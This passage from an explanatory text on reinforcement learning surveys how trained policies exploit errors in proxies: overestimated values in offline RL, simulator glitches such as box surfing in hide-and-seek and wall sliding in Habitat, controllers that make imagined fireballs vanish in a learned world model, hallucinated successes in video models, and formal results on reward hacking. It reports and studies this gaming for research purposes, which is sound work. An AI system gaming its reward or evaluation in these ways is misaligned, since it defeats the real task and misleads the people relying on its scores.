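| Robotic hand turning a pen | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Four-legged robot in a small maze | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Four-legged robot in a very large maze | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The researchers fitted these networks using only recorded actions in the targets, without a maximum over next actions, so repeated maximisation during training cannot explain the result. They attribute it to how common neural networks extrapolate. ReLU units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, and a network built from them becomes approximately linear far from the data. If its value estimate is rising at the edge of the data, the estimate keeps rising until the action reaches its physical limit.

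This is a case of the extremal effect. A robot with many joints is especially vulnerable, because an estimated value that rises with one joint's command is enough to pull the chosen action away from the data. Layer normalisation, a standard technique that rescales the signals inside a network, limits how high the estimates can go, but the last column shows that it hardly changed which actions had the highest estimates.

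The measurements show that the actions the network values most highly are far from typical recorded ones, where the data provide little evidence for those values. Large actions are not necessarily bad, since some tasks require full force.

### Is overestimation still the main obstacle?

Much current research assumes that overestimation is a serious problem in offline RL. Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as serious and worse than in online RL. They modified TD3+BC, which adds imitation of the data to TD3, to make a more cautious version called TD3PA. TD3PA calculates targets from nearby actions on which two value networks agree more closely.

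Overestimation was measured by running each policy from 1,000 randomly chosen states and comparing its actual discounted return with the estimate. The table lists these gaps alongside the policies' scores, normalised so that 100 is roughly expert performance.

| Dataset | TD3+BC: gap | TD3+BC: score | TD3PA: gap | TD3PA: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 132.9 | 48.3 | 17.5 | 46.4 |
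| HalfCheetah, medium and expert | 341.4 | 90.7 | 16.4 | 92.1 |
| HalfCheetah, medium replay | 149.8 | 44.6 | 15.8 | 44.7 |
| Small maze | 86.4 | 78.6 | 54.2 | 95.0 |
| Medium maze | 110.1 | 10.6 | 79.4 | 87.4 |
| Large maze | 110.9 | 0.2 | 64.3 | 65.2 |

The maze results support the view that overestimation is a major obstacle. In the large maze, the score rose from almost zero to 65.2 when the gap fell by 42%. The four-legged robot must make a long series of good choices in that maze before it receives any reward, so errors can accumulate over many steps.

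On HalfCheetah, by contrast, the gap fell by 95% on the mixed medium and expert data, but the score rose by only 1.4 points. On the medium data, the score fell. This is probably because imitation already keeps TD3+BC near the recorded actions. If the network overrates all of those actions by a similar amount, their ranking stays the same and the policy chooses as well as it would without the error.

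Even in the mazes, the average gap does not fully explain performance. Conservative Q-learning, which lowers the values of actions outside the data, had a gap of 65.8 in the large maze, almost the same as TD3PA's, but scored only 15.8. Errors matter when they change which action looks best, and an average over many states does not isolate those errors.

The evidence on robot policies is also mixed. On a simulated robotic hand with 24 degrees of freedom, TD3+BC scored 0.0 after learning from 25 human demonstrations, while TD3PA scored 62.0. Implicit Q-learning, which avoids estimating the values of unrecorded actions, scored 71.5. On a larger dataset for the same hand, which included actions by a policy trained by imitation, TD3PA scored 62.6 and implicit Q-learning scored 37.3. If overestimation were the only difficulty, avoiding unrecorded actions should have worked well on both datasets.

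Zhang and colleagues also tested TD3PA on seven tasks designed to include practical difficulties such as time delays. Over three random seeds, its total score was only 3.8% above TD3+BC's, and it scored lower than TD3+BC on a rocket-recovery task. Overestimation can still ruin an offline policy, but once a method keeps the policy near its data, reducing the remaining overestimation may bring little benefit. The quality of the data and the harm from excessive caution may then matter more.

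These robots were all simulated, so the results do not establish how much overestimation limits policies on physical machines. However, in simulation, researchers could test the effect of overestimation more directly by replacing the learned values with accurate ones calculated from simulated runs, leaving the rest of the training method unchanged, and measuring how much the policy improves.

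## Policies trained in physics simulators

These offline RL tests used only simulated robots, so a policy that did well in simulation had succeeded at its task. When a policy has to run on a physical robot, the simulator is also a proxy, and training can favour movements that the real robot cannot make.

### What a simulator approximates

Real motion is continuous, but a simulator calculates it in short steps, often a few thousandths of a second or less. Contact between bodies is especially difficult to simulate. Many simulators let two bodies overlap slightly and then push them apart with a force that grows with the overlap. Simulators usually describe friction with a few numbers per pair of surfaces, although a real floor may be dusty in one place and wet in another. A simulated motor may respond at once, while a real one takes time to build up force.

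Simulated sensors and movements are often too exact. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) studied Habitat, a simulator of building interiors. In the version used for a 2019 competition, a command to move forward 0.25 metres moved the robot exactly that far unless it hit something, and the simulator always gave the robot its exact position. On a real robot, position estimates from the wheel and motion sensors were off by about 40 centimetres. A laser scanner reduced the error to 7 centimetres.

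Better measurements remove only some of a simulator's errors. *Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation* (Yu and Liu, 2026) distinguishes wrong constants from errors that remain when the constants are right. For example, engineers can estimate the friction of snow from a robot's path across it, but the simulator's equations may still leave out effects that matter. Errors in the robot's sensors can also distort a simulated copy of its surroundings.

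### How an error becomes a way to move

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who use artificial evolution. One concerns Karl Sims, who evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks in the 1990s. His simulator at first used Euler's method, which assumes that speed and acceleration stay constant during each step. This worked well for ordinary motion, but some swimming creatures twitched small body parts very quickly, and the accumulated errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

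A weight bouncing on a frictionless spring shows how this can happen. Its true energy never changes, but Euler's method multiplies the energy at every step by

1 + ω²h²

where h is the length of the step and ω is 2π times the number of bounces per second. With steps of a thousandth of a second, a weight that bounces once a second gains about 4% in energy each second. At ten bounces a second, its energy grows about fifty-fold each second. A designer who checked the simulator only on slow movements could easily miss the problem.

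In a later project, Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells, and the robots came to exploit the simulator's choice of time step:

1. To save computing time, the simulator used longer steps for bodies with fewer cells, which it assumed were more stable.
2. During a long step, a cell at the bottom of the body could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision.
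3. The simulator then pushed the cell back out with an upward force, which gave the body energy it had not had before.
4. The body vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground.
5. Selection favoured bodies that moved well, so the robots evolved to have only a few cells.

The gain depends strongly on the time step h. If the ground acts like a spring of stiffness k, a cell of mass m that sinks in undetected can gain up to kh²/m times its kinetic energy at each landing. For a one-gram cell and a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, the limit is 1% with a step of 0.0001 seconds and 100% with a step of 0.001 seconds. Cheney's team fixed the problem by adding damping at the ground, raising the minimum body size and changing how the simulator chose its steps.

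Reinforcement learning also favours policies that exploit simulator errors to raise their score. Muratore and colleagues warn that the resulting behaviour can damage a real robot, and they call the overestimate of performance "simulation optimisation bias".

### Wrong physics and wrong rewards

Many of the other cases that Lehman and colleagues report also come from faulty physics. Some of Sims's jumping creatures knocked two corners of their own bodies together, which triggered an error in the collision code and threw them into the air. In the video game NERO, robots evolved a wiggle that let them walk up vertical walls. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, with a score that rewarded low mechanical stress. If the braking force was too large for the computer to store, the number could roll over to zero, like a car's odometer, which gave extremely violent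 braking a perfect score.

Sims also encountered reward hacking when he scored creatures on land by their average speed over ten seconds. They grew tall and fell over. The simulated physics did not need correcting, because a real tower also gains speed as it falls. Sims instead changed the test, giving each creature time to settle before its movement counted. The simulated swimmers that got free energy from twitching, by contrast, were doing something a real swimmer could not.

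These accounts do not show how common simulator exploits are. The organisers chose them from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, and researchers are more likely to remember and submit striking failures.

### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), researchers at OpenAI trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator. The hiders earned a point at each step when all of them were out of sight and lost a point otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite reward. The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps in place far from the shelter.

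After 380 million games, the seekers found a way around this defence. They brought a box to a locked ramp, used the ramp to climb onto the box, and "surfed" the box to the shelter. This would be impossible in reality, but the simulator let agents apply a force to themselves even when they were off the ground, and a box moved with any agent that held it. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before building their shelter.

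The ramp defence had appeared after roughly 110 to 130 million games, and Baker and colleagues expected it to be the last stage. If they had stopped training there, they would have seen no surfing and might have concluded that the simulator was sound. OpenAI wrote that agents quite often exploit an environment or its physics engine in ways its builders did not intend.

Surfing counts as model exploitation if the objective is to learn skills that would work in the physical world, because it relies on an error in the simulator. But the simulator is the real environment if the objective is only to win this particular game, and surfing is then a clever move. Baker and colleagues list surfing both as one of six stages of skill and as an unwanted exploit of the environment's design.

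### The robots that slid along walls

Kadian and colleagues tested navigation policies both in simulation and on a robot, whereas no one planned to run the hide-and-seek agents on real machines. They trained nine policies in Habitat, using three kinds of visual input and different simulator settings. They then arranged cardboard obstacles in three layouts in a laboratory room and scanned each layout to make a virtual copy. Each policy drove five routes per layout, three times each, both in the virtual copy and on a small wheeled robot in the room. The 405 real runs took about 40 hours.

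The two measures were the success rate and SPL, a score that also takes route length into account. Under SPL, a failed run scores 0, and a successful run scores the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken. A robot that drives five metres when the shortest route is four scores 0.8.

Nearly all the policies had success rates close to 100% in the simulator, but their results on the robot varied widely. One cause was that the simulated robot slid along walls when it hit them instead of stopping. Habitat also measured each move as a straight line from start to finish, even if that line passed through the wall. The policies learned to cut corners this way. On the real robot, a bump sensor stopped the wheels on contact.

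Kadian and colleagues then turned off sliding and tested the same nine policies again, without retraining them.

| Comparison between simulator and robot | Sliding on | Sliding off |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of success rates | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation of SPL | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of policies in opposite order by SPL, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |

Both columns use perfectly accurate movement, so they differ only in sliding. The correlations are imprecise because there were only nine policies. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.55 to 0.75 for the first success correlation and from about 0.41 to 0.97 for the second. Kadian and colleagues chose the final settings for having the highest correlation among 22 combinations of sliding and movement noise. The optimizer's curse applies here too, so a new set of policies would probably give a somewhat lower correlation.

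The correlation between simulated and real scores shows whether a simulator is useful for comparing policies, but it does not measure exploitation directly. If sliding added 0.2 to every policy's simulated score, the correlation would not change. A low correlation can also arise without exploitation. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) found a correlation of −0.475 between a standard set of simulated tasks and real robots, and 0.895 for simulations built to match the real conditions. The policies on the real robots had learned from real demonstrations, so they could not have learned simulator exploits.

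### Exploitation or lack of preparation

A policy that does worse on a robot than in simulation may have exploited an error in the simulator, or it may be unprepared for something the simulator left out. The robot with the mug exploits an error when its simulated gripper never slips, because this leads it to choose the quick carry, which is the wrong action in reality.

Suppose instead that the simulator models slipping correctly, but the real kitchen is so dark that the robot's camera often fails to detect the mug. If this halves both returns, the careful carry falls from 7.29 to about 3.6 and the quick carry from 6.3 to about 3.2. The robot does badly, but the careful carry it chose is still the better option.

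*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines a model as exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment. A model can meet this definition even if training never finds those policies. This kind of reversal can also come from lack of preparation, if one policy happens to cope better than the other with conditions that neither met in training.

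An experiment can distinguish a policy that exploits a simulator error from one that is merely unprepared by correcting only the suspected error. Researchers would train one policy in the faulty simulator and a second in the corrected one, then test both policies in both simulators. If the first policy exploits the error, it should outscore the second in the faulty simulator and score lower than it in the corrected one. The quick carry does this, scoring 9 against 7.29 in the faulty simulator and 6.3 against 7.29 in the corrected one. If the first policy is merely unprepared, it should score lower in the corrected simulator without outscoring the second in the faulty one.

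The boundary is sometimes unclear. A policy might do slightly better in the bright simulator by relying on exact colours that only bright light shows. It would be using a regularity that the real kitchen lacks, although nothing it does is physically impossible.

Averages calculated here from Kadian and colleagues' SPL scores allow a rough version of this test. Three policies were trained with sliding and six without, and each group is split equally among the three kinds of visual input.

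| Where the policies ran | Trained with sliding | Trained without sliding |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the laboratory, sliding on | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Copy of the laboratory, sliding off | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Real laboratory | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Scanned buildings, sliding on | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Scanned buildings, sliding off | 0.34 | 0.46 |

In both settings, turning off sliding reduced performance more for the policies that had trained with it, as expected if they had learned to depend on it. But on average these policies did slightly better than the others on the real robot. Kadian and colleagues write that policies which exploit sliding "fail disastrously in the real world". A robot that tries to slide round a corner does get stuck, and the best policy on the real robot had trained without sliding, but the averages do not show disastrous failure. The comparison is imperfect because only the policies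 that trained without sliding had also trained with noisy movements.

### Useful skills from a faulty simulator

Sliding still affected research results years later. *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf, 2025) studied robots that must find the place shown in a photograph. Earlier work had reported a 92% success rate for a small network trained only by reinforcement learning, close to the 94% of DEBiT, a larger network that had first learned to judge the relative position of two images. The small network's code left sliding on, Habitat's default, while DEBiT's code turned it off.

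Monaci and colleagues retrained both under the same conditions and obtained these success rates:

| Training and test | Small network | DEBiT |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested with sliding | 83.6% | 90.5% |
| Trained with sliding, tested without | 54.6% | 59.5% |
| Trained and tested without sliding | 31.7% | 81.7% |
| Trained with sliding, then further trained and tested without | 65.7% | 79.6% |

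Both policies lost about 30 percentage points when sliding was turned off after training. The small network failed mainly by running out of time, mostly because it got stuck far from the goal. Monaci and colleagues think it had probably learned to slide along obstacles.

However, when tested without sliding along obstacles, the small network did better if it had trained with sliding. The paper's explanation is that a beginner that can't slide keeps getting stuck and rarely reaches the goal, so it gets little practice at recognising the goal or covering the last few metres. With sliding, it reaches the goal more often and learns skills that remain useful in the corrected simulator. DEBiT, which already had the visual skill to recognise the goal, did much better when it trained without sliding from the start.

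The same simulator error can therefore both inflate a policy's score and help the policy learn. For the small network, starting with sliding and then continuing without it worked best of these procedures. A developer who saw only the fall from 83.6% to 54.6% might wrongly conclude that training with sliding was a mistake.

### Noise and the reality gap

Jakobi and colleagues studied adding noise to the simulated sensors and motors, which can protect even against some unknown errors in the simulator. Without noise, a simulated robot gets exactly the same reading every time it stands in the same place, and a controller can come to depend on tiny differences between readings. The controller that circled its arena by making exact ninety-degree turns relied on precision that the real robot lacked.

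Noise makes such details not worth exploiting. Suppose one behaviour earns 10 points if the robot turns to within one degree of the right angle and nothing otherwise, while a more tolerant behaviour always earns 7. With perfect turns, the precise behaviour earns more. If the turns have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of five degrees, the precise behaviour succeeds only 16% of the time and earns 1.6 points on average, so training favours the tolerant one.

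Too much simulated noise causes the opposite mistake. If the real robot's errors have a standard deviation of only half a degree, the precise behaviour succeeds 95% of the time and earns 9.5, but a policy trained with the larger errors would never learn it. Jakobi and colleagues found the best match between simulated and real behaviour when the simulated noise was about as large as the real noise. *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality* also recommends basing the simulation on measurements from the real robot and calibrating it with tests on that robot.

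Evolutionary roboticists later extended the idea beyond noise. They randomly varied simulator features that had no reliable counterpart in reality, changing them from one trial to the next so that a controller could not succeed consistently by relying on them. Domain randomisation similarly varies properties such as mass and friction during training.

Adding small random errors to a simulator does not hide a large systematic one. For example, a robot with noisy wheels still slides along a wall if the simulator allows sliding. But results from Kadian and colleagues suggest that noise can make a policy more robust. They trained pairs of policies without sliding, one with the movement noise measured on this type of robot and one with half as much. On the real robot, the policies trained with full noise had higher SPL for all three kinds of visual input (0.74 against 0.59, 0.66 against 0.53,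 and 0.44 against 0.33).

Yet when they used the simulator to test policies, its results matched the real robot's most closely without noise. They suspect that their noise model did not reflect real conditions. The best noise for training a policy to run on a real robot may therefore differ from the best noise for predicting how well it will do there.

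## Policies trained in learned world models

Kadian and colleagues could turn off sliding because people had written the simulator's rules and could find the faulty one. In a learned world model, a neural network learns the rules from recordings, so there is no faulty line of code for an engineer to correct.

### Fitting and using a world model

Maximum-likelihood training adjusts the network's parameters θ to maximise

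Σ ln p_θ(s′ | s, a)

summed over the recorded transitions, in each of which action a in state s led to state s′. When the states are camera images, many models first compress each image into a short list of numbers and then predict the next list.

A planner uses the model while the robot is running. It tries many action sequences in the model, carries out the first action of the best one, observes the result and searches again. Each new observation limits how long the planner can follow a false prediction. A policy is trained inside the model beforehand, and the learning algorithm treats the predicted states and rewards as real. The policy's errors may go uncorrected until somebody tests it on the robot.

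The Dreamer agents, developed by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, train policies on imagined experience. Schiewer, Subramoney and Wiskott (2024), in *Exploring the limits of Hierarchical World Models in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the type of model involved, the recurrent state-space model:

1. A recurrent network updates a memory from the previous state and action.
2. When a real observation is available, a second network combines it with the memory to estimate the current state.
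3. A third network guesses that estimate from the memory alone. Training reduces the KL divergence between the guess and the estimate.
4. Further networks turn the state into a predicted observation, a reward and the chance that the episode ends.

During imagination, the real observations stop after a few steps, and the model then relies on the guesses.

### How errors compound

Training scores the model one step at a time, starting from real data. In a rollout, which is a chain of predictions, each step after the first starts from the model's own output. Suppose the model misplaces a robot by 1 centimetre per step, and each step also enlarges the existing error by a tenth, as might happen when a robot is tipping over. After k steps, the error in centimetres is

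10 (1.1ᵏ − 1)

If a world model adds 1 centimetre of error at each step and the existing error also grows by a tenth, the total error is 1 centimetre after one step, 16 after ten, 57 after twenty and more than 11 metres after fifty. A test of single-step predictions would measure only the first of these errors. If each step instead shrank the existing error by a tenth, the total would never exceed 10 centimetres, so the usable length of a rollout depends on the task. Schiewer and colleagues put the reasonable maximum for recurrent state-space models at around 15 to 20 steps.

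Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *WoVR* that the error a world model adds at each step can also grow during policy training, because the policy's actions drift away from the model's training data.

Compounding errors alone would make some imagined returns too high and others too low, but training favours the ones that are too high. *RENEW* gives the example of a maze in which the real route to the goal takes seven steps, but the model allows a three-step route through a wall. With a reward of 10 at the goal and γ = 0.9, the real route is worth 4.78 and the false one 7.29. Once the policy finds the false route by chance, each imagined success makes the policy more likely to take it again, and no real transition contradicts the model.

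### The game without fireballs

The classic experiment on model exploitation comes from *World Models* and uses a VizDoom level called Take Cover, in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the player. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. The task counts as solved if the average score over 100 consecutive games is above 750.

The researchers recorded 10,000 games of random play. They trained one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and another to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. Working entirely inside this model, they then used an evolutionary method to train a controller with only 1,088 parameters.

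In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting at all during some imagined games. It could also move so that a fireball disappeared as it began to form. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), a later version of the work, explains that such a policy usually fails in the real game because it visits states far from the training data, where the model is wrong. Unlike a human player, who sees only the screen, the controller also received the model's internal memory as an input, which made it easier to find movements that manipulated the model.

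To fix this, the researchers made the model more random. The model predicts several possible futures, such as one in which a monster fires and one in which it does not, and a temperature setting, τ, controls how randomly it samples from them. The researchers trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested each one in the real game.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
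|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the lowest temperature, the controller survived almost to the limit in the model but did slightly worse than random play in the real game. The 17-step difference could easily be chance if the ± figures are standard deviations over 100 games, but either way the controller had learned nothing useful for the real game.

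At τ = 0.1 the imagined monsters never fired, whatever the controller did, so it could score almost perfectly without learning to dodge. This is closer to lack of preparation than to exploitation. The policy that put out fireballs is a clearer case of exploitation, because its own movements caused the model's error.

At τ = 1.15, the model was harder than the real game, and the controller beat both the 750-step target and the public leaderboard's best score of 820. But the researchers could identify the best temperature only by testing in the real game. The score in the model fell with every increase in temperature, so a developer who relied on it would have chosen 0.1, the setting with the worst real score.

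### Short rollouts from real states

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, took a different approach, which they called model-based policy optimization (MBPO). It repeats four steps:

1. The policy acts in the real environment, and the system stores the transitions.
2. Several networks learn to predict the stored transitions.
3. The system picks stored states at random and lets the current policy act in the model for k steps from each.
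4. The policy trains on these imagined steps.

Each imagined rollout then starts from a real state, so errors grow over only k steps, even in a task of 1,000 steps. In the earlier example, the error after five steps is 6 centimetres. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) adds that the stored data determine both where the model is accurate and where the rollouts start, and that longer rollouts can take the policy further from those data.

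Janner and colleagues first bounded how much worse a policy can do in reality than in full-length rollouts. If η is its real return and η̂ its return in the model, then

η ≥ η̂ − [2γr_max(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1−γ)² + 4r_max ε_π/(1−γ)]

Here r_max is the largest possible reward, ε_m is the model's error on the recorded data, and ε_π is how far the policy has moved since it collected that data. Both ε terms use total variation distance, the largest difference between two distributions' probabilities for the same event.

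The bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1, a model error of 0.01 and no change in the policy, it allows a gap of 198, although no return can exceed 100.

For rollouts of k steps, a second bound uses ε_m′, the model's error on the states that the new policy visits. Combining two of its terms gives

η ≥ η_branch − 2r_max [γᵏε_π/(1−γ)² + kε_m′/(1−γ)]

where η_branch is the return when the old policy acts in the real environment first and the new one then takes k steps in the model. The first term in the brackets shrinks as k grows, because longer rollouts show more of the new policy's own behaviour. The second grows with k because the model's errors add up. An extra step improves the bound as long as γᵏε_π is greater than ε_m′.

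With γ = 0.99 and a policy change of 0.1, the bound gives a best rollout length of 69 steps if the model's error is 0.05 and 11 steps if it is 0.09. If the error is 0.1 or more, the best length is zero, which means not using the model at all. The best length would also be zero if the model's error always rose by twice the change in the policy, as the researchers first cautiously assumed. They therefore measured how the error grows as the policy changes, and found that it grows more slowly when the model has more training data.

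Even so, the bound is too loose to guarantee anything in this example. With an error of 0.09, increasing the rollout length from zero model steps to the optimal 11 reduces the allowed gap from 2,000 to 1,989, but the largest possible return is only 100. The formula shows why a moderate length might be best, but the evidence that short rollouts work comes from experiments.

| Rollout length on Hopper | Result |
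|---|---|
| Rising from 1 to 15 steps during training | Best performance |
| 1 step throughout | Much of the benefit remained |
| 200 steps | Worse than shorter rollouts, though the model was still accurate enough to use |
| 500 steps | Too inaccurate for effective learning |

On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as soft actor-critic, a method without a world model, did after 3 million. Once developers trust the model, the policy's updates often use 5 to 20 times as many imagined transitions as real ones, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

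Janner and colleagues also checked whether policies exploited the model. On Hopper, a trained policy's returns in the model and in the real environment were highly correlated, and across the tasks the model tended to underestimate real returns. They suggest that a policy may not exploit the model at all if the rollouts are short enough. However, their method also used several networks and kept collecting real data, so the result does not isolate the effect of rollout length. Short rollouts also rely on a learned value function to estimate later rewards, and that function can have errors too.

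### From Dreamer to video models

Researchers have continued to train policies inside compact models like Dreamer's. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 paper by Hafner and colleagues as one example. Policies have also continued to exploit such models. Schiewer and colleagues stacked two recurrent state-space models, with the upper one predicting in larger time steps, and identified exploitation of the upper model as a central obstacle. Their agent's final returns were no higher than those of traditional methods.

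In 2025 and 2026, several groups used video generators to train vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The video generator takes the current image and the policy's movements and produces the next frames. A reward model then estimates whether the generated video shows a success. The policy therefore trains on two proxies, the generated video and the reward model's output, and either can be wrong.

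In *WoVR*, Jiang and colleagues show a case where the video model generated a successful grasp but the robot failed when it carried out the actions. They and others call such mismatches hallucinations. In *HaWMPO*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people inspect 50 short generated clips of simulated robot tasks, and the inspectors judged 18 to be hallucinated.

The usual training method gives such errors more influence on hard tasks. It generates a group of attempts from the same starting point and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose one of eight attempts is a false success with a reward of 1, and the other seven fail with a reward of 0. The standard weight for an attempt is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The false success therefore gets +2.47, and each correctly predicted failure gets −0.35. If six of the other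 attempts had truly succeeded, the false success would get only +0.35.

A world model trained on few failures may be especially prone to predicting false successes. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) argues that a world model must be able to generate realistic failures, or the policy can overfit to overly optimistic predictions.

Jiang and colleagues start some rollouts from recorded states near critical moments, such as those where the policy has been failing. As in MBPO, this shortens the chain of predictions. They also update the video model once with new recordings of the improved policy. They tested the method on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, starting with a policy trained on one demonstration per task. Each training method could use up to 2,500 recorded attempts per group of tasks.

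| Method | Average success | Success on long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 40.5% | 13.8% |
| Reinforcement learning without a world model | 44.6% | 14.6% |
| WMPO, an earlier video-model method | 50.9% | 13.8% |
| WoVR | 69.5% | 35.8% |

WMPO's lack of progress on long tasks is consistent with compounding errors. However, the comparison with WoVR does not isolate the effect of short rollouts, because the two methods also used different video models and only WoVR updated its model.

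The newest results extend this approach to longer tasks on real robots. In *WoVR+*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) divided phone packaging into four stages and let the policy practise each one from its own starting states. Success on the whole task rose from 30% to 75%. They also smoothed the random variation in the policy's movements during training, because jerky movements made the video model's predictions worse.

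Chen and colleagues reduced the reward for attempts that another network judged unreliable, and success on two real tasks rose from 67.5% to 80%. Each policy had only 40 trials, so this was a rise from 27 successes to 32, which could be due to chance.

These studies suggest that a policy can improve in a video model that contains exploitable errors. But its real success rate alone does not show how much the policy exploited those errors, because a policy that succeeds 75% of the time in reality might succeed 76% or 100% of the time in the model. Measuring the gap requires both rates for the same trained policy, like the pairs of scores Ha and Schmidhuber reported for their game.

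### Why accurate predictions are not enough

Researchers who use video models to evaluate policies compare success rates in imagined and real attempts. *PiL-World* (2026) uses judges to label both kinds of attempt and takes the absolute difference between the two rates. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), predicted and real success rates correlated at 0.983 across six robot policies, each tested in 90 sessions. In *PlayWorld* (2026), the correlation was 0.877 across 18 policies.

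These policies had not trained inside the models that evaluated them. In the first correlation study, the video model also received a fixed list of the policy's actions, so the policy could not react to false images. As with physics simulators, a high correlation shows that a model is useful for comparing existing policies. It does not show that the model would stay accurate for a policy trained to score well in it.

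In *World Models*, scores in the model and in the real game correlate at about −0.91 across the five temperatures. This correlation is not directly comparable, because each controller had its own version of the model, but it shows how misleading a model's scores can be for a controller trained inside it.

In the maze example, the model can be accurate on the recordings but much less accurate on the steps the trained policy takes. Suppose one in every 1,000 recorded transitions is an attempt to walk through the faulty wall, and the model predicts all the others correctly. Its accuracy on the recordings is 99.9%. The trained policy always takes the three-step route, and one of those steps goes through the wall, so the model correctly predicts only 67% of the policy's steps.

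As with a reward model's accuracy, the average reflects the behaviour that produced the test data, and training changes that behaviour.

A world model's errors can also cancel out in an average. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared success rates imagined by a world model with those in a physics simulator, which stood in for reality, across 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty. The model overestimated success by only 0.42 percentage points on average, but the typical error in either direction was 7.08 points. A policy trained in such a model could learn to favour situations where the model is too optimistic.

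The older models in the comparison had a typical error of 12.92 points and overestimated weak policies the most. The line fitted to their results predicts 18% success for a policy that actually succeeds 10% of the time, but 91% for one that succeeds 90% of the time. The models often showed failed grasps as completed. This is a particular problem for training because a policy that is still learning a task fails often.

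*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* argues that efficient planning requires a world model that predicts accurately, and that safe planning also requires the model to rank policies correctly. The paper derives a planning horizon within which any misranking stays below a chosen size.

### Outside attackers

Attackers can also cause world models to fail. Rathbun and colleagues study an attacker who makes small changes to camera images so that a world model misjudges the robot's situation or the effects of its actions. The attacker aims either to make a planner or policy behave in a particular way or to make an unsafe policy look good in an evaluation.

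Policy optimisation can cause a learned world model to make wrong predictions without an attacker or altered images. The policy only chooses actions, but training reinforces those that score well, including any that score well because the model is wrong. A policy can also move as far from the recorded data as its training allows, whereas an attacker's changes to an image must stay within a small limit.

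The two problems therefore need different defences. Rathbun and colleagues recommend training the model's image encoder to ignore small changes in the image. This would not help with the maze, because the model could still predict the same nonexistent opening in the wall for every version of the image. Their definition of a robustly accurate model requires correct predictions on unaltered images as well as consistent ones on altered images. Stopping the policy from using the false route requires keeping it away from the wall or correcting the model's prediction. The correction could come from new recordings or, as *RENEW* proposes, from people's judgements of which imagined sequences look physically realistic.

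## When a proxy must rank some policies wrongly

New recordings or human judgements can correct an error in a learned model, such as a false opening in a maze, but other errors may remain. Since 2022, researchers have worked out how accurate a proxy reward function or environment model must be to prevent any policy from exploiting its errors. For most sets of policies, the proxy must rank them all in the same order as their performance on the real task. Any other proxy either gives every policy the same score or ranks some worse policy above a better one, although the difference between the two may be tiny.

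### Hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if some pair of policies, π and π′, satisfies

J₁(π) > J₁(π′) and J₂(π′) > J₂(π)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. If the first is the true reward and the second is the proxy, π is the better policy but π′ gets the higher score. A tie under either reward does not count as a reversal.

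Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point under the true reward. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen is unhackable. Whenever it scores one set of rooms above another, the first set is at least as good, because it includes more of the two rewarded rooms and the kitchen can add only 1 point to the second set. A proxy that gives points only for the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more together.

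Wrong weights can be harmless too. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, a proxy that gives 1 point for each never reverses the true order of two policies. If the kitchen is worth 3 points instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it scores the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, though they are truly worth only 2.5.

### Why small changes matter

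Some proxies in this example are unhackable, but only because the robot either cleans a room or does not. If it could also clean a room with some probability, a proxy that gives no reward for the kitchen would rank some policies wrongly. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, is worth 0.5 points under both the proxy and the true reward. Cleaning only the kitchen is worth 0 points under the proxy but 1 point under the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

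Skalse and colleagues prove that, in every environment with finitely many states and actions, any two rewards that are nontrivial and not equivalent are hackable if the set of policies contains an open set. A reward is trivial if it gives all the policies the same return, and two rewards are equivalent if they rank all the policies identically. An open set is a region where every action probability can change slightly in any direction without leaving the set.

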